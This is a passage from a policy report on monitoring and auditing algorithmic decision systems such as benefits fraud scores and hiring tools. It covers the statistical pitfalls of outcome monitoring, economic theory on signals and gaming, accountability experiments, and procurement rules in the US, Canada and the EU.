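The study also shows why scores and final decisions need to be measured separately. The doctors corrected very little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

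The detailed data came from one hospital, and a count of illnesses is an imperfect measure of who needs help. Still, the blood tests and other measurements supported the same conclusion. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later records, which outsiders rarely get.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. The bank knows its default rate is 5%, but it doesn't know how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the lending decision determines which outcomes the bank can record.

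The benefits agency has the same problem with the 95,000 claims it doesn't investigate. It could investigate 200 of them, chosen at random. If ten turned out to be fraudulent, the agency could estimate that it misses around 4,750 frauds a year, with a wide margin of error. The drawback is that it would be investigating 200 people who gave no particular cause for suspicion. The bank's equivalent is lending to some people it expects to default, which is harder to justify to shareholders.

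### Groups that differ to begin with

Comparing how often investigations succeed in each group can give the wrong answer about whether an agency treats the groups fairly. Suppose the agency investigates any claim with at least a 20% chance of fraud, whatever the claimant's age. Among younger claimants, 100 claims have a 25% chance and 100 have a 75% chance, so investigators find fraud in half of them. Among older claimants, 300 claims have a 25% chance and 100 have a 75% chance, so the success rate is 37.5%. A monitor might conclude that the agency investigates older people on weaker evidence, although it applies the same threshold to everyone.

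Outcome monitoring can also miss real unfairness. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold to 10% for older claimants only, and investigates 100 of their claims with a 15% chance of fraud and 100 with an 85% chance. The success rate is again 50%, the same as for younger claimants, so a monitor comparing the two rates would not detect the lower threshold.

This problem is known as infra-marginality. An average success rate includes many people far above the threshold, but a difference in thresholds affects only the people close to it. Monitors can avoid the problem by comparing borderline cases, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in their simulation. But there may be few such cases, so the sample may again be too small.

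### Missing group data

A monitor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and also selects ten of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 55 out of 150, or 37%. The true ratio would then be 0.73, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the published ratio would pass. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change whether a tool passes in the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools.

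*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data protection law may prevent organisations from collecting sensitive personal attributes, and that there are proven mathematical limits to estimating fairness without them.

In the United States, the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring reports EEO-1 to EEO-6, in which employers, unions and schools break down their workforce or membership by race and sex. The reports don't cover rejected applicants, so outsiders can't use them to calculate an impact ratio. But New York's hiring law takes its race and sex categories from EEO-1, and outsiders would lose figures for comparison if the reports ended.

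### Outcomes that come late, or that the decision changes

If most defaults happen in the second year of a loan, a bank may use a new lending model for more than a year before it learns that the model is poor. The bank can watch an earlier sign, such as missed first payments, a practice that *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls proxy monitoring. It then has to check that the early sign predicts default, and does so equally well for each group, because a convenient substitute can fail badly, as Obermeyer and colleagues' study shows.

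Another approach is to monitor the model's behaviour for signs of trouble. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method that detects worsening performance from disagreement between plausible versions of a model on new cases. It doesn't need the true outcomes of those cases, and it is meant to ignore harmless changes. Tests on image and healthcare data were encouraging, though its detection rate varied more between runs, and its statistical guarantees depend on certain assumptions. Because such methods look for deterioration, they would not have detected wage averaging in Michigan's system if the system did it from the first day.

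Decisions can also alter the outcome a monitor wants to measure. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that 60 of 100 patients will end up in hospital without extra care, and a care programme then keeps 30 of those 60 out. The monitor counts 30 admissions and may conclude that the algorithm exaggerates risk, even though the programme prevented the other 30. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before using patients' later health as their measure.

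At the benefits agency, the effect could run in the opposite direction. Suppose an official wrongly stops a claimant's payments. The claimant misses her rent, and the missed rent raises her next fraud score. If the agency counts her as a repeat suspect, its mistake has made the score look more accurate. A monitor can reduce the problem by using evidence from before the decision, or by comparing people just above the cut-off with similar people just below it.

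### Checking every month

Repeated checks create false alarms. Suppose the agency tests for a gap between groups every month, using new claims and a 5% significance level each time. Even if the system treats the groups alike, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A stricter test would lower that chance, but it would let small, lasting gaps go unnoticed.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) compares two ways of monitoring a live system. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates measures of bias for each scheduled period and sends an alert when that period's confidence interval lies outside an allowed range. The alternative, a CUSUM monitor, keeps a running total of small excesses over the limit. If the agency tolerates a gap of four percentage points and the real gap is five, the confidence interval for a single month may never lie outside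 the allowed range. The running total would grow by about one point a month, so an alarm set at six points would go off after about six months.

Few organisations seem to make fairness a priority in monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry literature, found that ensuring fairness made up 3.3% of the monitoring goals it recorded, compared with 18.8% for detecting a decline in performance.

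Suppliers also update their systems while outsiders are still collecting data. If the agency's supplier changes the score in March, the evidence from January and February concerns a different system. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* summarises work by Ajarra and Basu (2026), who worked out how many cases an auditor needs when the owner may keep changing the model, and which changes leave the equality of selection rates intact. An outsider who has recruited 300 of the 385 people she needs from each group may have to start again after an update, unless the supplier tells her what changed.

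## The argument for combining process and outcome monitoring

Writers on oversight often recommend both kinds of monitoring. Mökander, for example, distinguishes audits that test what a system produces from given inputs from audits that examine how its provider manages quality. He finds that researchers working on one seldom engage with those working on the other, and he wants auditors to link the two. But two checks cost more than one, and the second may find little that the first did not. The case for paying for both has four premises:

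1. Process and outcome monitoring each miss faults that the other can find.
2. Their errors are partly independent, so a system that slips past one check may still fail the other.
3. People who answer for only one measure will work to that measure and neglect the rest.
4. The second check is worth its cost.

### What a second signal can add

The DUO and Michigan cases support the claim that process and outcome monitoring each miss something. Reviewers would not have found DUO's risk criterion by counting errors, or learned from design documents how many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong.

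Economists have a more general result. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who pays an agent for work she cannot see. She sees only the result, x, which depends partly on the agent's effort, a, and partly on luck. He asked when she would do better by also using a second signal, y, such as a supervisor's report. His answer, the informativeness principle, is that y is worth having if and only if it tells her something about the agent's effort that she could not learn from x. In symbols, y is worthless exactly when

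**f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)**

Here f is the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent's effort is a. Effort enters only through h, which does not depend on y. If the principal compares two levels of effort, g cancels out, and the comparison depends on x alone. Once she knows x, learning y cannot change her estimate of how hard the agent worked.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, illustrates this with insurance. A break-in is some evidence that the householder took too few precautions. If precautions affect only the chance of a break-in, the size of the loss adds no evidence about whether the householder took them, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest.

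At the benefits agency, the outcome x could be the share of investigations that find fraud. If it falls from 50% to 35%, the supplier may have skipped a retest, or fraudsters may have changed their methods. The supplier's test records are informative because they would help the agency tell which happened. A quarterly report that only repeats the 35% figure adds no information about the cause.

The result holds no matter how unreliable the second signal is, as long as it costs nothing, so even casual supervision has some value. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the result as the most robust in the theory of hidden effort, and it has influenced thinking about regulation.

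But the proof does not show how much a signal is worth. It also assumes that the principal can fine-tune the agent's pay for every combination of x and y. Holmström notes that if the principal must choose from a limited set of simple contracts, an informative signal may not help. A regulator who can only approve or ban a system is in much the same position. A slightly suspicious log file may be real evidence and still not justify either step.

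### A thousand systems and two flags

How much a second check helps depends on how often both checks fail on the same system. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 scoring systems, of which 100 are faulty. Process reviewers flag 70% of the faulty systems and 20% of the sound ones. Outcome tests flag 60% of the faulty systems and 10% of the sound ones.

Neither flag is strong evidence of a fault by itself. The reviewers flag 70 faulty systems and 180 sound ones, so a system they flag has a 28% chance of being faulty. The outcome tests flag 60 faulty systems and 90 sound ones, so the chance for a system they flag is 40%.

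If the two checks err independently, the outcome tests will also flag 60% of the 70 faulty systems that the reviewers caught, or 42. They will wrongly flag 10% of the reviewers' 180 false alarms, or 18. A system flagged by both checks therefore has a 70% chance of being faulty.

| Result of the two checks | Faulty systems | Sound systems | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 42 | 18 | 70% |
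| Only the process review flags it | 28 | 162 | 15% |
| Only the outcome test flags it | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Neither flags it | 12 | 648 | 2% |

The regulator still has to decide what to do about systems with a single flag. If she acts on either flag, she misses only 12% of the faulty systems but also acts on 252 sound ones, or 28%. If she waits for both flags, she acts on only 2% of the sound systems but misses 58% of the faulty ones. She might act on either flag where a fault can make a family lose its home, and wait for both before suspending a service that people depend on.

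This argument assumes that the two checks are independent, which is doubtful when both use the operator's data. Mökander points out that safety auditors depend on the cooperation of the organisations they examine and often struggle to get the evidence they need. He expects AI auditors to have the same trouble because intellectual property and privacy laws limit their access.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 faulty systems escape both checks because the operator's database leaves out the people those systems harmed. The reviewers still flag 70 faulty systems and the outcome tests still flag 60, but all of these are among the other 80. Even if the checks err independently on those 80, an overseer who acts on either flag now misses about 22 of the 100 faulty systems, up from 12.

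In the worst case, the process review flags every system that the outcome test flags, faulty or sound. A system with both flags then has a 40% chance of being faulty, the same as with an outcome flag alone. Acting on either flag catches 70 faulty systems, the same as process review alone. The regulator has paid for two checks, but neither way of combining them does better than using just one.

The errors of process and outcome monitoring are partly independent only if someone makes them so, and an overseer can help by getting evidence from other sources. In Michigan, a reviewer who relied on averaged quarterly wages would have repeated the computer's mistake, while one who asked the employer for weekly pay records could have caught it. Tribunal decisions and interviews with claimants would also help, though people who appeal or agree to an interview may differ from those who don't.

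### Working to the measure

The premise about gaming comes from the part of the theory that deals with agents who have several tasks. In Holmström's 1979 model, the agent has one task and chooses how hard to work at it, but real employees must divide their time among several. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect such pay to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

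With a single task, the best bonus rate in the simplest version of their model is

**α = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)**

In this formula, r is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and σ² is the noise in the measure. A principal should tie less pay to a less reliable measure. For example, if r and c are both 1, the bonus rate is 0.5 when σ² is 1 and 0.2 when σ² is 4.

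When the agent has two tasks that compete for the same hours and finds an hour on either equally burdensome, she will spend all her paid effort on the task with the higher bonus. To get both done, the principal must set equal bonus rates. If the principal cannot measure one task at all, its bonus rate must be zero, so the other must be zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best, provided that the unmeasured task is essential and the agent will do some work without a bonus.

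Holmström's lecture describes what can happen when organisations ignore this. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily and tightened their targets. Some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The fake accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

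A regulator of automated hiring that checks only the impact ratio for interview invitations could give an employer an incentive to invite more women to a short telephone call and then reject them. The published ratio would improve while the number of women hired stayed the same. Records of the later hiring stages would expose this, so a second kind of monitoring can help.

The theory does not show that it always will. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that one could instead weaken the reward for the easily measured task. A regulator could, for example, publish impact ratios without fining anyone over them. They also suggest dividing the work, with one person doing the easily measured tasks and another doing the rest. At the benefits agency, staff who answer for the share of successful investigations would then have no say over whether the agency may lawfully use housing records.

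If the regulator uses two measures, the consequences of failing each need to be similarly severe. An operator that faces a large fine for a poor ratio but only a letter for missing logs will concentrate on the ratio. A poor process measure also gives staff a second target to game, for example by completing paperwork just to satisfy it. The evidence indicates that a single high-stakes measure encourages gaming, but adding another measure is only one possible response.

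### Officials who conform because someone is watching

Seeing more can leave an overseer worse off, although the informativeness principle seems to imply otherwise. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) shows how this can happen with experts who care about their reputations and whose pay cannot depend on what the overseer observes. In this setting, seeing the consequences of an expert's action helps the overseer, but seeing the action itself can make the expert perform worse.

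His worked example can easily be adapted to the benefits agency. In this version, half the claims are fraudulent and half the officials are able, but no official knows whether she is one of them. An able official always recognises a fraudulent claim but is right about an honest one only half the time. The other officials are right half the time about either kind.

If the manager learns only whether an official was right, the official does best by following her own impression. Across all officials, this gives the right answer in five cases out of eight.

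The manager then starts looking at the decisions too. Able officials get an impression of fraud more often than the others do, so a finding of fraud makes an official look able. Consider one who privately thinks a claim is honest:

- If the claim is honest, the manager gives her a 50% chance of being able whichever answer she gives.
- If the claim is fraudulent, calling it fraud raises that chance to two thirds. Calling it honest lowers it to zero, because an able official would have recognised the fraud.

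She can therefore only gain by calling it fraud. Every official reasons the same way, so they stop using their impressions and all give the same answer. They are right only half the time, and the manager can no longer tell which officials are capable.

The damage occurs only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able officials also recognised honest claims at least 75% of the time, they could follow their impressions even with the manager watching. Prat also finds that looking at actions is safer when the principal is more likely to see the consequences, because fear of being wrong discourages people from conforming. His argument is therefore strongest against process monitoring without outcome monitoring, but it can also apply to the combination, since the manager in the example sees both.

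His evidence from practice is thin. He cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund clients question managers about their strategy, while mutual fund clients look mainly at yearly returns. This fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

The objection does not apply well to the software itself, which has no career concerns. A fraud-scoring model with fixed weights gives a claim the same score whether or not anyone reads its code, so an inspector can examine its training data, access records and version history without changing its output.

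It applies much better to the people around the software. An official may believe a claimant she has spoken to and want to close the case despite a high score. If her manager counts how often she departs from the score, she is safer going along with it. The agency would then formally keep a human step but lose the private knowledge that made it worth having. Developers may similarly be tempted to choose a conventional method that looks competent in a review, even if they have reason to think another would work better.

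An overseer can reduce this risk by judging departures from the score on whether they were right, using a re-decision sample. She can also wait until the result is known before opening the file. She can still find out what the official did, and can judge the decision and its result together. More than 30 countries have open-government codes, and according to Prat all of them permit some secrecy while officials are still deciding.

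### Experiments on process and outcome accountability

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments on how people perform when they expect to justify their reasoning (process accountability) or answer for their results (outcome accountability). In most of these experiments, people performed better under process accountability. They put less additional money into failing investments, gave better-calibrated probabilities, and searched for information more thoroughly.

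*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability consistently improved their judgements on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex ones.

Patil and colleagues also identify two flaws in the research. In most of the experiments, people had to justify their reasoning without knowing what the evaluator considered good reasoning, so they thought carefully and prepared for any question. In a real organisation, an official who knows what her manual requires can satisfy a reviewer by following it, even if the manual is wrong.

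The other flaw is that feeling respected could explain part of the difference between the groups. Participants in the process groups usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. Those in the outcome groups often received only a bonus for correct answers. A fraud investigator who has to defend each file to a suspicious auditor might not respond as well as the process groups did.

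A much longer experiment gave a different result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to four groups in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The tournament ran from August 2014 to June 2015 and had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Participants gave probabilities, wrote justifications, and could update both until the answer was known.

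| Group | What the forecasters answered for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Least accurate |
| Process | Following guidelines for good forecasting | Shared knowledge that helped others; less accurate than the outcome group |
| Outcome | Accuracy | More accurate than the process group, by a margin that grew over time |
| Hybrid | Both | More accurate than the process group; shared knowledge better than the outcome group |

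The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, when guidelines protect people from common mistakes, and to hold them back later. They suggest that people who answer only for results are freer to try different methods and keep what works. Forecasters who had to defend their thinking explained it in a way others could use.

For an organisation, this is some of the best experimental evidence for combining the two. The hybrid group did better than each pure group on the measure where that group was weaker. But a manager who cared only about individual accuracy would have had little reason to choose the hybrid over pure outcome accountability.

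Chang and colleagues acknowledge that any such contest can be unfair to one side, since critics can always say that the process guidelines were too vague or too burdensome. They deliberately kept their own guidelines moderate, like the advice a trainee doctor gets for diagnosing a new patient. The tournament's questions also had clear answers, which arrived within months. A benefits official may never learn whether a claim she approved was fraudulent, so nobody can hold her to account for that result in the same way.

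These experiments varied what individuals were held accountable for. They did not test a regulator's monitoring of an organisation and its software, so they are better evidence about officials and developers than about the system as a whole.

### When one kind of monitoring is enough

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted public agencies by whether their managers can observe the daily work, its effects on the world, both, or neither. His examples come from human administration, but the scheme suggests which checks are feasible for an automated system.

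| Wilson's type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example of an agency or its staff | Comparable automated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | An office that pays retirement pensions | Software that matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations |
| Craft | No | Yes | Detectives | A secret model that checks passport photographs |
| Procedural | Yes | No | A workplace-safety inspectorate | A documented model that refuses loans |
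| Coping | No | No | Police officers on patrol | A secret model that tells police where to patrol |

Outcome monitoring may be nearly enough for the fine-matching software, because errors come to light quickly when drivers receive other people's fines, and the agency can correct them easily. Oversight of the loan model has to rely mainly on process monitoring, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

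Automation can also move a task from one row to another. Nobody follows a patrol officer all day, but software can record every recommendation and every response to it. This makes the work visible, but its results remain as hard to observe as before. Wilson warned that managers in procedural agencies tend to care more about how staff do the job than about whether it achieves anything, and better logs could encourage the same habit.

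Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) divides a company's activity into planning, acting and output. A regulator can intervene at any of these stages by requiring companies to plan for their own risks, telling them which technology to use, or limiting what they produce. Her choice should depend on how well she can measure output and how similar the companies are.

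If a regulator can measure output well, she can set a standard for it and let companies decide how to meet it. Selection rates in hiring come fairly close to such a measure. If she can't measure output but the companies are much alike, she can prescribe a method. If she can't measure it and the companies differ widely, Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation, in which each company must analyse its own risks and write and follow a plan to control them. American food-safety rules take this approach with seafood processors, for example, who must identify the points where contamination could occur and monitor them.

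Fraud scoring seems to belong in this last group. Agencies use different data for different benefits, and a regulator can't easily count the honest people they wrongly accuse. But a regulator who reviews agencies' plans needs staff who can tell a serious plan from one written for show. Without such staff, the regulator would do better to spend the money on re-deciding a sample of cases, even a small one.

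Cost is often the deciding factor. Suppose the regulator with 1,000 systems pays £2,000 for an outcome test and £20,000 for a process review. Testing every system costs £2 million and flags 150, of which 60 are faulty. Reviewing those 150 costs another £3 million. If the two checks err independently, the reviews confirm 42 of the faulty systems and clear 72 of the 90 false alarms, but wrongly clear the other 18 faulty systems.

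Reviewing the remaining 850 systems would cost £17 million and find 28 more faulty ones, or about £607,000 for each one found. It would also wrongly flag 162 sound systems. That may be a reasonable price if each faulty system mistakenly stops the benefits of hundreds of families, but it would be far too much for software that sorts internal mail.

Holmström's 1979 paper suggests two cheaper arrangements, in which the principal checks the second signal either only after a bad result or at random. Reviewing only the systems with poor outcomes would miss a fraud score that works well because it draws on medical records unlawfully, so the regulator needs some random reviews too. Reviewing 85 of the 850 unflagged systems would cost £1.7 million and find about three faulty ones.

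Random reviews may also deter operators from neglecting their systems. In theory, even a tiny chance of inspection is enough if the inspection is accurate and the penalty can be high. But a review that misses 30% of faulty systems is not accurate, and a fine on a public benefits agency comes out of public money, which limits how high it can be. The regulator would therefore need to inspect more often than the theory suggests.

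## Second-party audits: the buyer checks the supplier

A regulator that oversees 1,000 systems can examine only a few closely, but an organisation that buys a system works with it every day. The buyer can demand access before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the business. It can also refuse to pay for poor work without waiting for a new law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector".

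The buyer also sees how the system performs on the buyer's own cases. FEMA, the US disaster-relief agency, bought software that assesses damage to buildings from aerial photographs. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that FEMA officials noticed the software had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and that they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave up a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing methods to justify the extra cost. An outside auditor might have reached the same conclusion, but would have had to persuade the VA to act on it.

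### Writing the checks into the contract

Before the fraud score goes into use, the benefits agency needs to secure the means to check its supplier, because it can't rely on the supplier's goodwill afterward.

| Contract term | What the agency could do with it | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the inputs, score and software version for each claim | Find out why the system selected a claimant | Process monitoring, and matching results to versions |
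| Documents on the training data and the definition of fraud | Question what the score predicts | Process monitoring |
| Test access | Run its own test cases through any version | Both |
| Notice of model changes | Test a new version before it affects anyone | Both |
| Outcome data: the right to keep scores, link them to investigation results and share them | Calculate error rates and compare groups | Outcome monitoring |
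| A right to stop | Suspend the score, or return to an earlier version | Acting on what either kind finds |

The agency might use its test access to run the score on 400 old claims that experienced staff have decided again, 100 of them fraudulent and 300 honest. It should keep these claims secret from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the score to do well on them. Suppose the current version flags 60 of the fraudulent claims and 30 of the honest ones, and in March the supplier offers an update that flags 66 fraudulent claims and 45 honest ones. With notice of the update and test access, the agency learns this before any claimant receives a letter.

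The agency's own investigators produce most of the outcome data, but if the supplier stores the scores and the agency loses access when the contract ends, nobody can later match the scores to tribunal decisions. The agency also needs to prepare another way of choosing 5,000 claims, or it will hesitate to switch the score off even when the contract gives it the right to.

### When buyer and supplier want the same answer

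The agency's managers chose the supplier and may have promised ministers savings, so they too may want the score to look good. Suppose the contract pays a bonus if at least half of the 5,000 investigations find fraud. Investigators find 2,300 frauds and 300 honest mistakes. If they record the mistakes as fraud, the success rate rises from 46% to 52%. The supplier gets its bonus, the managers can report a success, and 300 people are wrongly found to have committed fraud.

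Even an honest buyer may make a choice that claimants would reject. In the test, the March update catches six more frauds but wrongly flags 15 more honest people. An agency under pressure to recover money might well accept the update. The claimants did not sign the contract and normally cannot enforce it, so they have no say in the decision.

Many buyers also lack the skills to check what they have bought. GAO interviewed officials at five federal agencies, and officials at all five said limited access to experts, such as data scientists, was a problem. At the VA, officials buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier. GAO also examined 13 purchases in depth, though these were not a representative sample. In one, FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool to help draft disaster plans because it had deadlines to meet. That contract's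 terms did not let FEMA require testing after the purchase.

FEMA did not record what it told the damage-assessment software's supplier about the errors, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere may not have benefited. GAO reviewed purchases at four agencies, and none required staff to collect such lessons. A small employer buying a hiring tool would probably have fewer experts and less negotiating power than a federal department.

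### Evidence from factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands have checked their suppliers for decades, often by paying auditing companies to inspect factories for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

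Only the audits that brands paid for were second-party audits in the strict sense. Factories or their agents paid for some others, though the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Another 751 audits followed third-party protocols, and the factories may have chosen the protocol and the auditor. Leaving out those 751 hardly changed the results. The data did not include inspections by the brands' own employees.

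The researchers compared different audits of the same factory. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and each team needed a qualified leader. Differences between teams' findings are therefore more likely to reflect the auditors than the factories.

Teams found 4% fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before. They found about one more violation for every seven additional training courses their best-trained member had taken. Teams of men and women found 7% more violations than all-male teams. Auditors found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid.

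These differences are small, and a longer list of violations is not always more accurate, since nobody independently established how many there were. But the study counted only types of violation that the company's auditors interpreted the same way everywhere, which makes it less likely that some teams were simply stricter. The number of violations reported to a brand depends partly on who audited the factory, as well as on conditions there.

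Brands seldom took this into account. In interviews, managers said they chose auditing firms carefully but mostly let the firms pick the individual auditors. A benefits agency that hires a consultancy to test its fraud score could easily do the same. It would do better to ask how much training the reviewers have had, and to change them from time to time.

Software is harder to inspect than a factory in some ways, because an auditor can't see that a score treats unanswered letters as fraud the way they can see a locked fire exit. Switching suppliers may also be harder for an agency that has built its whole working routine around one product than for a brand, which can often move its orders to another factory.

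### American purchasing rules

US federal agencies must now put some of these terms in their contracts. The main rules are in a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB M-25-22). It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025 and older contracts that they renew or extend after that date. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

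Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every three or six months. Suppliers must provide the access and time needed for independent evaluation. The agency must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the supplier. It may let the supplier do the testing instead, but must supervise the tests closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

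Other protections are optional. OMB only encourages agencies to make suppliers test new versions against a performance standard, or go back to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should "consider" requiring notice of new features, and should decide "where practicable" what would make them stop using a system. The benefits agency could therefore comply without having a right to advance notice of the March update. Contracts must allow agencies to share test results internally, but need not allow them to share the results with the public.

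Later rules have added terms for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to update their purchasing policies for such models by March 2026. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, took effect in October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report changes that materially increase bias or worsen performance, and officials working at the benefits agency's pace would open nearly 100 investigations in that time.

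The clause would not help the benefits agency anyway, because it does not cover a conventional fraud score. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version applies only where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI capabilities in general.

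### How far American agencies comply

GAO's findings provide little evidence about compliance with M-25-22, because GAO analysed only contracts that agencies had signed by February 2025, two months before the memorandum appeared. There is more evidence on a companion memorandum about using AI, which required agencies to adopt certain safeguards for "high-impact" systems by 3 April 2026 or stop using them. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects, such as on access to a public programme. The safeguards include testing before launch, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal.

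FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some had, while a few appeared to have missed it entirely. The VA filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems in use and withdrew four others. NASA said that its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed both the monitoring arrangements and the independent review as incomplete. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor published updated inventories.

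Some agencies reclassified their systems, which removed the obligation. The Department of Energy moved two from high-impact to a lower category. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so this may have been reasonable. In August 2026 the government's personnel office similarly advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A rejected applicant might disagree, but the agency makes the classification, and it is also the one that would have to do the extra checks.

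### Canada's peer review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to have qualified experts review some automated decision systems. The department commissions this peer review, which is a second-party audit of the supplier if the department bought the system, but a review of the department's own work if it built the system. The directive also requires departments to monitor outcomes once the system is running.

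The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* found that the directive did not say when a review of a system should take place or require departments to release any information about completed reviews. Outsiders could hardly tell whether departments were complying. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches. Publication gives claimants something to challenge, but a review before launch can't find faults introduced by later updates.

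The directive also covers systems that departments buy. The government must keep a right to access their components, and may authorise outside parties to review and audit them. Such a term is easy to obtain when the contract is signed and would be much harder to obtain after a scandal.

### The European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the supplier and the buyer of a "high-risk" system. That category covers software for choosing job applicants and software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. It might be disputed whether the category also covers a score that only selects claims for investigation.

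Under Article 72, the provider, usually the supplier, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. This is called post-market monitoring. Deployers, the Act's term for operators, may supply some of the data. Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

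This division makes sense because each side has information the other lacks. If ten agencies use the same score and each receives four complaints from people with double-barrelled surnames, none of them may notice a pattern. The supplier would notice 40 complaints if the agencies passed them on. But the Act requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant", so a contract needs to specify which results the agency will send and how often. The Dutch agencies that outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what had left such questions open.

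Deployers that control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months, which is a short time for decisions about benefits. Michigan was still reviewing its fraud findings in 2017, two years after the period in question ended, and logs from that period would have been gone if they had been kept for only six months. The benefits agency should ask for logs to be kept for at least as long as a claimant can appeal.

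These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure compliance with them. They were due to start for hiring and benefits systems in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they are due to start in August 2028. Until the duties apply, a European agency that wants its supplier to monitor a system has to rely mainly on the contract and on other laws, such as the GDPR.

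### Which checks to leave to the buyer

The buying agency is well placed to test a system before accepting it, check each update, control who has access and count errors in its own cases. These jobs require regular access to the system and recur too often for a regulator to do them for every system. The agency also has a reason to check, because it usually loses money if the supplier does poor work.

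The agency is a poor judge of whether it should be scoring claimants at all, or how many honest people it may investigate for each fraud it finds. It also shouldn't have the final say on how its own officials use the score, since that would be a first-party audit. The agency can help most with these questions by giving outsiders access to the system. Its contract could allow a regulator or public auditor to read the logs and run their own test cases without asking the agency or the supplier for permission.

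## Third-party audits: who chooses and pays the auditor

A third-party auditor has no stake in the contract between supplier and buyer, so it can raise questions that neither wants to hear, such as whether a benefits agency should be scoring claimants at all. But the organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### The parts of independence

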